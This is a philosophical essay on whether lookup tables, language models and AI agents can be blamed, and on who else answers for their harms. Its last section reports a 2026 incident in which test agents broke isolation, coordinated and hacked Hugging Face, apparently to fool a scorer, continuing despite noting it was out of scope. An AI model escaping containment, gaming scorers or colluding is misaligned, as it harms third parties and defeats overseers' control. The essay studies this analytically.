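Some philosophers set the bar much lower. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 for a "mind-less morality", in which artificial agents can be moral agents without having mental states. As Véliz explains, they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an act that causes moral good or evil if it is the source of the act, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. (This is not Watson's sense of accountability, which concerns whether others can fairly sanction someone.)

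The card is not even accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Courtenage reports that they describe their agents as interactive, autonomous and adaptive, among other things. The card is interactive, since its output depends on what the nurse enters. But an autonomous agent can change state without responding directly to something outside it, and an adaptive agent can change its own rules. The card can do neither. Block's machine also responds only to the judge's input, and its rows stay the same however many conversations it has.

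A program that rewrites some of its own rules might qualify as a moral agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense. Véliz objects that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent unless we are prepared to praise or blame it for what it does. Floridi and Sanders could reply that it is useful to identify the source of a harm before asking about blame. That is true, and plane crash investigators do it routinely, but they can do it for a faulty bolt as well as for a program. Accountability in this sense seems closer to causal responsibility than to culpability, and Floridi and Sanders don't think such agents can be blamed.

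### The ruthless taxi

Altehenger and colleagues think some machines can be blamed. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. On a dark night, he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Turning back would take time, his passengers are deep in conversation, and nobody else is watching, so he drives over the man. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also to maximise profit, does the same in the same situation. They ask why Tesber isn't ruthless too if Travis is.

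Altehenger and colleagues are concerned only with attributability. To blame Tesber in this sense is to judge it negatively and disapprove of what it did, without resenting it or wanting to punish it. Scanlon and Smith thought that such blame depends on an agent's judgements, but Altehenger and colleagues follow Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder in basing it on desires instead. An agent is blameworthy for an act if its intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad explains the act, or if its lack of an intrinsic desire for what is right or good does. An intrinsic desire is one that doesn't depend on a more basic desire. On this account, Tesber is to blame because it has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people.

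A falling rock has no such desire either, so the account must explain why the rock isn't to blame. One restriction is that the agent's desires must make sense of what it does, as Tesber's desire for profit does. Another is that the missing desire must be one the agent could easily have had. We can say the crops failed because it didn't rain, but not because aliens failed to bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even if that would have saved the crops. Altehenger and colleagues say Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing, whereas nothing so simple would give one to a toddler or a dog.

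But can a taxi want anything at all? They consider four theories of desire.

| To desire something is, roughly, to have | Does the taxi? | Does the dispensing card? |
|---|---|---|
| a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Yes | No, it has no beliefs |
| a state whose function is to cause such actions | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| a learning system that signals reward when it registers the thing | Yes, if it learns this way | No, it never learns |
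| a disposition to feel pleasure at the thing | Unsettled | Presumably not |

The verdicts on the taxi come from Altehenger and colleagues. The card fails on every theory, so nothing it wants or fails to want can explain the 40. Block's machine never learns either, so it has no desires on the reward theory, which Arpaly and Schroeder accept. On the theory in the first row, whether the machine has desires depends on whether it has beliefs, which brings back the dispute between Block and McDermott.

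The account may still count too many things as blameworthy. Suppose the hospital replaces the card with a box that tries different doses, and patients press a button when they feel comfortable. Each press makes the box more likely to repeat the last dose. The doses creep up until someone dies. On the reward theory, the box seems to want button presses, and the engineers could easily have added another button to discourage fatal doses. Yet it would be very odd to call the box ruthless.

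Altehenger and colleagues could reply that they require the missing desire to represent the right thing in the right way, and that a second button wouldn't give the box any concept of killing. This seems correct, but it raises the standard for Tesber. To have a desire to avoid killing people, the taxi would need to grasp what killing is, not just slow down when its sensors detect a certain shape. So an account that started with desires alone ends up requiring some understanding of consequences, at least in the version of the taxi that its designers could have built.

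### Companies and tables

Companies seem to show that something can be to blame without having a mind like ours. If a chemical company saves money by dumping waste in a river, people blame the company, not just its directors, and may boycott its products. But nobody thinks the company feels anything. Courtenage takes this as evidence that consciousness is not necessary for responsibility. He adds that it isn't sufficient either, since children and people with dementia are conscious and we don't normally hold them responsible.

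He proposes that a responsible company meets three conditions: it controls its choices through its management structure, it acts on its aims and its picture of the world, and it knows what harm is and what harm will follow from its choices. The company's knowledge of harm is in its policies, which its committees use to compare options. A machine could apparently meet the conditions in a similar way, since engineers could write a definition of harm into its code or train it on examples.

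The card doesn't meet these conditions. Even if the hospital printed "A dose that kills the patient is harmful" across the top, the fatal row would still list 40. Block's machine contains many accurate statements about harm but never uses them to choose between replies.

The chemical company's written policy has no knowledge either. The company knows that its waste is poisonous because some of its staff have read and understood the policy. As Semler notes, companies are not conscious as groups, but their members are, so someone who thinks that blame requires consciousness can say that the members supply it. The same applies to understanding. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that anything we hold to account must respond to penalties, and that people do so partly because they can suffer. A fine can likewise change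 what a company does because its managers and owners mind losing money, whereas a fine on the card would matter only to the hospital.

Courtenage also concludes that present machines are not responsible, but for a different reason. He compares design to secret manipulation, because a designer decides what a machine will want and how it will choose. He leaves open whether a machine with a very loose design might be free enough to be responsible. A company is designed too, but its members can reject its original aims and adopt new ones. Design can't be the whole difference between a company and a table, though, because the card that formed from spilt ink had no designer. Unlike a company, a card contains nobody who could read the fatal row, realise it would kill someone, and refuse to give the dose.

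## The people behind the table

The dispensing card could not have refused to give the fatal dose, but somebody made it and somebody put it on the ward. If the card is not to blame for the man's death, perhaps one of them is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) imagines a giant lookup table that controls a human body in place of the brain, much as Block's bigger machine controls a robot. The body writes philosophy papers about its own consciousness. Yudkowsky asks where the table came from.

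### Following the improbability

Philosophers don't usually have to explain how the objects in their thought experiments came to exist. Yudkowsky thinks this lookup table is an exception, because almost every possible table would produce gibberish, so something must have picked out one that discusses consciousness as a person would. He calls the search for that something Follow-The-Improbability. He adapted it from a game that the physicist Richard Feynman played as a boy with his father, who asked him what made a toy go. The answers led from the toy's spring to Richard, who had wound it, then to the food that gave him energy, and then to the sun that made the food grow.

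According to Yudkowsky, the obvious way to make the table is for someone to take a specification of a human brain and work out in advance how it would respond to everything. In that case the talk about consciousness comes from a conscious being, and the table only passes it on. He compares this to a mobile phone: talk about consciousness can come out of a phone because a person is speaking at the other end. Block considered comparing the table to a two-way radio, but rejected the comparison because the programmers never hear the question. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's argument, which is about where the conversation came from, not what the machine can do by itself.

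Someone might reply that the table came about at random. Yudkowsky answers that a random process would produce an enormous number of tables, nearly all of them useless, and something would still have to pick out the right one. If it did so by design, it is probably conscious, and the table still only relays its words, as a phone would. If the philosopher insists that the pick was pure luck, Yudkowsky says the philosopher has chosen the table himself by specifying it. But he concedes that if someone did draw such a table by chance, the table would not be conscious. If every possible table existed somewhere, no lucky draw would be needed, and some tables would produce talk about consciousness although nobody had chosen them.

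Yudkowsky's method can trace the dispensing card's competence to its source, but it can't trace blame for a fatal row, which is usually a lapse in competence. Seven of the eight doses on the card are right. If a machine had filled the rows with random whole numbers from 1 to 50, the chance of getting all seven right would be about 1 in 780 billion, so we can be confident that somebody worked them out. We can't infer the same about the 40, because 49 of the fifty possible numbers would have been wrong for that patient, so a wrong dose needs no special explanation.

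The method works better when the harm itself looks improbable. Suppose a card with a thousand rows is wrong only in the row that fits the nephew's uncle. An innocent mistake would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in that row, so an investigator would want to know whether the nephew had been near the card.

Blame also differs from energy in that it isn't conserved. A physicist who traces energy back will always find a source, but someone who traces a fatal dose back may find a careless pharmacist, a bolt of lightning that damaged a printer, or three people who are each seriously to blame. Tracing the causes produces a list of suspects, who must still meet the conditions of knowledge and freedom to be blamed.

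### Four ways to get a fatal row

Suppose a company turns the pharmacist's doses into a card and sells it to the hospital. The people who might be to blame now include the pharmacist who chose the doses, whoever compiled them into rows, the seller, and the nurse who used the card. What each of them could have known depends on how the 40 got onto the card.

In the original story, the 40 is a slip that the pharmacist could have caught by checking, so she received a small score on the formal measure of blame. If a typist at the company made the slip, the pharmacist is innocent unless she had agreed to read the proofs. The company could have asked a second pharmacist to check the card, which would have taken a few minutes, so whoever decided against it shares the blame. The nurse's blame depends on what she could see. On the full card, 40 stands out among doses of 1 to 10 milligrams, and we might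 expect her to query it. If she had only the box with three switches, she saw a single number and could compare it only with what she knew from her training.

Now suppose that the pharmacist knew the man was coming into hospital, wanted him dead, and wrote 40 on purpose. The card is the same, but she is a murderer, even though she was at home when he died and a well-meaning nurse gave him the drug. The company and the nurse could have known exactly as much as before, so they are just as careless, although people may pay less attention to them once there is a murderer to blame. An investigator could not learn any of this from the card and would need other evidence, such as the pharmacist's notes or bank statements.

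Or perhaps nobody wrote the doses. The company built a computer model of a doctor and used a compiler like McDermott's to turn the model into eight rows. If the compiler changed a 4 to a 40, its programmers may be to blame, provided they knew or should have known that it made such errors. If the compiler worked correctly, the wrong dose came from the model, and no one at the company had thought of the number 40. But the staff could have known that doctors make mistakes and that a model of one probably would too, and they could have read the eight rows before selling them.

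If McDermott is right that such a model could have mental states, the simulated doctor might also be to blame. It might have been careless or even malicious, and the card would be passing on its decision as Yudkowsky's phone passes on a voice. The simulated doctor would have existed only while the compiler was running, so nobody could punish it now, but the same is true of a human poisoner who has died. If the model had no mind, we have to look instead at the people who chose to rely on it.

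People can be to blame for a card's harm even if its entries were filled in at random. Suppose a machine puts a random whole number from 1 to 50 in each of the card's eight rows, and any dose of 40 or more is fatal. Each row then has a 22% chance of being fatal, and the chance that at least one of the eight is fatal is about 86%. Nobody could have predicted that a particular row would read 40, but anyone who sells the card knowing how it was made is reckless towards every patient on the ward. Even if the card formed from spilt ink and had no maker, someone still found it and chose to hang it up for nurses to use.

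### Tables too long to read

In all four cases, somebody could have prevented the death by reading eight rows. But a table that covers thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion rows, and a person who read one row a second without sleeping would need 34 years to finish it. Sampling wouldn't help much. If just one row is fatal, an inspector who reads 10,000 rows at random has about one chance in 100,000 of finding it.

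The pharmacist already knows that any dose over 10 milligrams is unsafe, so a computer could quickly search the billion rows for one. There is no such rule for the replies in Block's machine, since "Take another one if it still hurts" may be kind in one conversation and lethal in another, and the tree is far too large to search. The machine's makers might be nearly certain that it contained fatal replies without being able to find any of them.

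After a death, the reply is easy to find because the transcript leads directly to the row the machine used, however large the table is. This helps whoever has to repair the machine, but blame depends on whether anyone could have found the row before the death, and finding it afterwards doesn't show that they could.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who had worked as a programmer, described a similar problem, which is still known by the title of his paper, *The responsibility gap*. He considers machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. Ordinarily, an operator is responsible for what he does with a machine as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If it does something the manual doesn't mention, such as failing to stop when he brakes, he lacks the control that responsibility requires. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so in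 principle neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do, and Matthias concludes that neither can be responsible for it. He argues that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

A lookup table never learns, and it lists its response to every input, so Matthias's argument doesn't strictly cover it. But if the table is too long for anyone to read in full, that list gives an operator very little control. If unpredictability creates a responsibility gap, a sufficiently large table creates one too.

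Blame depends on what exactly people were unable to predict. The seller of the random card doesn't know which patient it will kill, but he knows that it will probably kill somebody, and that is enough to make him reckless. There is a gap in blame only if the makers could not have foreseen even this kind of harm, or if they foresaw it and the risk was worth taking. Suppose that a vast dosing table kills one patient in a million, while doctors working without it kill one in a thousand. The hospital is right to use the table, and when it kills a patient, nobody is at fault. This is a real gap, but medicine has long had gaps like it. Doctors give vaccines, for example, knowing that very rarely someone reacts badly.

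Robert Sparrow thinks that such gaps are unacceptable in war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, such as deliberately bombing soldiers who were trying to surrender. He rejects blaming the programmers, because they designed the weapon to make its own choices, or the commanding officer who ordered its use, because the officer could not control those choices. He also rejects blaming the machine, because punishing it makes no sense. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

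His reason for clearing the programmers wouldn't clear people who wrote a table by hand, because they left the machine no choices to make. If a row in Block's machine contained the order to bomb, someone on the team wrote that order, though perhaps for a different situation. His reason for clearing the officer is also open to doubt. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already provides a way to decide who is responsible for what such weapons do.

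Another proposal is that a senior person accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, as if signing a blank cheque. Somebody would then have to answer for the deaths, but he wouldn't be culpable for them, just as a mother who offers to go to prison in her son's place doesn't become guilty of his crime. He might be culpable for signing, though, if the weapon was obviously unsafe.

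The philosopher John Danaher was more concerned with the wish to punish. As Gogoshin (2024) explains in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Danaher argued in 2016 that the public looks to the law to manage its urge for retribution. If machines do serious harm and nobody is a fit target for punishment, people may lose trust in the rule of law. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that the urge is suspect. That may be true, but people would still feel it. Peter Königs's reply seems better. He pointed out that legal sanctions can have purposes other than retribution, such as preventing further deaths, and that these may satisfy the public's desire for justice.

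### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard, who called the supposed gap the "techno-responsibility gap", argued in 2021 that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of technology. This is plausible if holding something responsible means demanding an explanation and putting things right, since a hospital can investigate a card, correct it or tear it up. It is less plausible for culpability, because people could extend their practices to the card, as the Thasians did to their statue, without making it deserve blame or punishment.

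Gogoshin accepts that there are gaps but denies that AI makes matters much worse. Sceptics about free will have long doubted that anyone truly deserves blame, and there is evidence that blaming people does harm. Gogoshin thinks two aims of blame are worth keeping. One is to reduce harm by encouraging responsible behaviour. The other is to get people to take responsibility, sometimes even for things they didn't fully control. The philosopher Elinor Mason, for example, argues that a person can choose to take responsibility for a bias she could not help, because she values her relationship with the person it hurt.

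Neither aim requires the machine to be guilty. After the overdose, a hospital manager could tell the widow that the card was the hospital's, explain what went wrong, and have two people check every card from then on. If the pharmacist wrote 40 by mistake, she might well care more about this than about seeing the pharmacist suffer. But if the pharmacist wrote it on purpose, an apology and a new procedure would leave out something important. Gogoshin partly allows for this, rejecting retribution for its own sake but agreeing that someone who does grave and malicious harm can't simply get away with it.

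In the malicious case, however, we can hold the pharmacist responsible. Responsibility gaps mostly arise when nobody meant any harm, which is also when punishment seems least important. The exceptions would be machines that can themselves be malicious, such as the simulated doctor if it had a mind, or perhaps Sparrow's weapon.

### Blaming the nearest person

Blaming the wrong person for a harm may be more worrying than blaming no one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote in 2019 about what she called "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company that made it. The operator of the Therac-25 was in this position, since she pressed the keys but had not designed the error messages,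 whose design led her to ignore them. A nurse who has only a box with three switches is in the same position, especially if the hospital makes her sign for every dose.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would direct more attention to people in the nurse's position. His "Downstream Principle" holds that whoever receives an output is free to refuse it, so whoever accepts it and acts on it is responsible. This reverses the direction in which Yudkowsky looks for responsibility. The principle is reasonable for a nurse who could see all eight doses, because she had grounds to refuse the 40, but it is harsh on a nurse with the box. Taken literally, it would even make the patient responsible, since he was free not to swallow what the nurse gave him. Burgess does say that an AI agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for it, and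 he warns against looking for human scapegoats. But his principle starts with the last person to accept an output, who will often have known very little about it.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, looked for arrangements in which nobody could be held accountable however hard people tried. They sorted the obstacles described in 15 papers on AI accountability, then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project (13 in technical jobs, seven in law and seven working on the social side of AI). From these they listed 20 conditions in nine categories. For example, responsibility may be spread across several organisations, a company may use its terms of service to shift blame to users, or the person formally in charge may have no power to intervene, as in Elish's cases.

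Two of the conditions came up only in the interviews. Some professionals asserted that nobody can punish an algorithm, without giving the legal or philosophical reasons that scholars give. Others had little or no contact with the standards that were supposed to guide their work. One engineer said that you can trace a problem in traditional software to line 300 of a file, but that problems in AI systems are harder to trace. By this test, even an enormous lookup table is traditional software. A computer science professor compared AI to a dog that bites someone, because the victim sues the owner, not the dog.

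Nguyen and colleagues tested their list on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, for over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. They acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, since they consider it the most autonomous agent publicly documented. They note that the original interviewers had not set out to ask about all the conditions. So the study is better evidence of what kinds of obstacle exist than of how common they are.

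Its title also overstates its findings. Nguyen and colleagues place the conditions on a scale, from those a company can fix by deciding who is in charge to those no reform can fix, because a machine can't experience punishment or remorse. That is a good reason not to hold the machine accountable, but it doesn't clear any of the people around it. Nguyen and colleagues themselves say that governments can still make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict the use of such systems.

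### Liability without a guilty machine

Courts and legislatures have mostly taken the professor's view of the dog. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page of the website, they could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

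The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. These words are Rivers's description of an argument that the airline had barely explained, but later accounts have attributed them to the airline. One is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which quotes a BBC report.

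The tribunal member answered that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that it didn't matter whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada never told him how the chatbot worked, so it might have been a lookup table, but he didn't need to know. He found, without naming any careless employee, that the company had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate.

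Business Law Today points out that the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

California has since ruled out the argument by statute. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Two business groups feared that it would also exclude relevant evidence about how a system had behaved. The final text addresses this concern by allowing every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability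 and other people's fault.

So a company in California can't argue in court that the machine did it, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. That argument is very close to Matthias's reason for thinking there is a responsibility gap. The statute defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The dispensing card infers nothing, so the statute may not cover it, though a seller who argued that his card had acted autonomously would presumably lose anyway.

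The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products doesn't require the victim to prove that anyone was careless. It will apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text). According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. If the company sells its doses as a program after that date and the program kills the man, his widow must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. She needn't find out whether the 40 came from a slip, malice, a simulated doctor or a random number. If the company is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. If the program's complexity makes proof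 excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect is likely, and the court must then presume one unless the company rebuts the presumption. The company can't avoid any of this through its contract terms.

The manufacturer does have one defence that could matter for very large tables. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence is hopeless for a table of eight rows, but a manufacturer might try it for a table that nobody could finish reading. If it succeeded, the widow would get no compensation under the directive. She could reply that reading any particular row required no advance in science, and that the company chose to sell a table with more rows than it could check.

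## How far present AI systems resemble the table

In one sense, every language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is a lookup table. Companies sell these models, although nobody sells a literal table with more rows than anyone could check.

### Turning a model into a table

A language model takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is finished. If the program always picks the most probable token, each input has just one output, apart from slight variation caused by rounding on some hardware. The model accepts only a limited length of input, so the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, someone could run the model on every input and record each one beside its output in a table.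 The table would answer exactly as the model does, just as McDermott's compiled list answers exactly as Aunt Bertha would.

Most chatbots pick each next token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. The table can do the same if each row lists those probabilities and a random process picks the token.

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the input is 1,000 tokens long, or about a page and a half of English. There are 50,000 possibilities for each position, so the table needs 50,000^1,000 rows, or about 10^4,699. A model that stores a trillion numbers has one number for every 10^4,687 rows. Training can't have covered most of the rows either, because even a hundred trillion tokens of text contain at most 10^14 passages of this length. The model must therefore compute its answers to nearly all possible inputs without having seen them in training.

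The size argument rules out only a table with one stored row per input. A program that prints "Ask your doctor" for every input also covers 10^4,699 rows while storing almost nothing. A pocket calculator could replace a dosing table with a billion rows without any understanding of kidneys. A program could also search its stored text for the passage most like the input and copy whatever came next, which would make it a lookup table that tolerates inexact matches. To rule out these possibilities, we need to know how good the model's answers to new inputs are and how it arrives at them.

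Some philosophers think the second question doesn't matter. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that what someone believes or thinks depends only on how their brain's outputs depend on its inputs. His example is a version of Block's machine in which an enormous Excel workbook replaces a person's brain. A computer finds the current state of the senses in the first column of a sheet, sends the muscles the instruction in the second column, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. On his view, this workbook has the same beliefs as the brain it replaced. Pelczar doesn't claim that we can already tell whether today's language models think, but if he is right, whether they compute their answers or look them up makes no difference to whether they think.

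Pelczar describes the rival view, that the processing between input and output also matters, as the dominant one. Block's verdict on his machine also depends on this view, and anyone who accepts it has a reason to look inside the model.

### Memorised books and planned rhymes

Some of what researchers have found inside language models resembles a table. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. For that book, the model is close to a lookup table, although it has no separate row for each passage. But even the largest models in the study hadn't memorised most of the books.

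Other work has found something more like calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built a simplified copy of the model from components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the components affected one another. Then they altered the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

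In one test, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity representing Texas appeared before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Activity for "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and much of the same activity appeared in all three languages.

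Block's machine could produce the same couplet and the same capital, but nothing in it would correspond to Texas. Its designers could change one row so that the answer about Dallas became "Sacramento" without changing any other answer. In the language model, one representation contributes to many answers, which is presumably how a limited set of stored numbers can handle so many inputs.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the simplified copy leaves out part of what the original does. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also a very modest kind of planning. One result suggests that a machine's confession may not describe what it actually did. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another, but when asked how it had done this, it described the schoolbook method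 of carrying the one.

So a model's account of itself may simply repeat what people usually say, though it need not always do so. In a later experiment, described in Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Lindsey inserted activity for a known concept into a model and checked whether this affected the model's reports about its own state. Sometimes it did, but very unreliably.

### Whether picking a token is making a choice

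We can accept that a language model computes its answers and still deny that it could be responsible for them. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives an argument of this kind:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. To do this, the agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
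4. Language models have neither such thoughts nor this way of regarding their actions.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet says thoughts have "intrinsic intentionality" when they mean something to the thinker. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, she is mistaken. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like the thermometer's reading, because the model learns from training which tokens tend to follow which and never encounters the things the tokens stand for. He thinks this is largely true even of models that also process images, since they often neglect the image in favour of the text.

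He adds that picking at random makes the output unpredictable but doesn't give it an author. He is also unimpressed by models that write out several lines of reasoning before they answer, because they choose among these lines by likelihood, consistency or a score that people have supplied, without recognising any of them as a reason.

Keshet is right about random picking, as the box with the radioactive atom showed. But if models make choices, they might make them earlier, when they calculate the probabilities, rather than when the program picks a token. Describing that calculation as statistics doesn't show that it leaves out reasons, just as describing a nurse's brain activity as electrical signals doesn't show that she never deliberates.

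Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models don't sample while they are being trained, which is true when they learn to predict existing text. But many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they sample attempts at tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Their own successes and failures therefore shape them, as well as patterns in what people have written. This doesn't prove that their words mean anything to them, since the dosing box with the button also learned from rewards without understanding what a patient was.

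The best reply concerns functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet answers that giving the same outputs for the same inputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a good answer to Pelczar, but most functionalists care about what happens between input and output. They could say that the activity for Texas is about Texas because of what it does inside the model. Keshet would presumably answer that the activity still means nothing to the model, but then he needs to explain what else meaning would require. His paper doesn't give a test that a person would pass and a model with the right internal organisation would fail.

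### Responsibility as a standing

Fenoglio thinks responsibility is a standing that people give one another, so it is a mistake to search the machine for a property that would make it responsible. A doctor who says that a dose is safe commits herself, because she is speaking within a practice in which others can challenge her, ask for her reasons, and stop trusting her or punish her if she was wrong.

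Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person judges whether the output is correct and answers for it, and the output counts as advice or evidence only if the person treats it that way. On this view, more capable models make the consequences more serious but don't change who is responsible, and a language model is in exactly the same position as the dispensing card, whatever happens inside either.

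This fits how institutions behave now. The tribunal in the Air Canada case didn't need to know how the chatbot worked before it held the airline responsible. But institutions can give or refuse a standing unfairly. English law once denied married women the standing to make most contracts, which was unjust because they were as capable of keeping a contract as anyone else. The Thasians seem to have made the opposite mistake when they prosecuted a statue. If capacities help decide who should have a standing, we can't treat them as a secondary matter.

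Fenoglio could reply that being fit for a standing isn't the same as having it, just as a good candidate for judge is not yet a judge. That seems true, but culpability is more like the candidate's fitness than the judge's appointment. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the standing they now lack. To decide whether they should, those institutions would need evidence about what the systems can do.

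### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked as agents that could act on a computer for long periods without a person approving each step. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and relied on isolated environments to contain them.

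METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got into parts of its systems and obtained some private data. For the investigation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting.

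Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents had worked out how to get the flag by cheating, but they had also read that the scorer would check whether they had got it in the intended way. METR concludes that their main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it classified about 60 as having this main motive and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts.

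OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and its technical report compares the attack to other cases in which models earned a reward in an unintended way. As METR admits, the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent could want to read earlier attempts for either reason. Whatever the motive, the attack gained the agents nothing. They could have submitted the flag and passed, because the version of the test that OpenAI was running never checked how an agent had got it.

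The transcripts make it hard to believe the suggestion in an early Fortune report (2026) that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One noted that it was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. A few considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

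OpenAI had to answer for the incident. It told Hugging Face what it had found, announced its involvement on 21 July, and cut off its own researchers' access to the main model. Nobody demanded an apology from the model, which makes its treatment a clear case of what Strawson called the objective attitude. OpenAI's account describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is accurate but doesn't clear the company. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of test, which were already leaving one another messages, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

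A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI calls that suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court agrees, there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because people at OpenAI could have known that their agents might carry out such an attack. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

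### Goals, plans, knowledge and wrong

METR freely describes what the agents believed and wanted. These words are convenient, but we need to ask which of them the evidence supports.

The word "goal" seems fair for these agents. Many carried on although they already had the flag, so by the test with Bob's garage, they were not after the flag itself. A passing score fits better, though it doesn't explain why some agents risked their own tasks, or even ended their own runs, to get information for the others. There is no sign that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face, and one decided not to restart or delete the company's machines because of the ethical risk. Hugging Face's position was more like that of Alice, whose car burned because it was near the garage.

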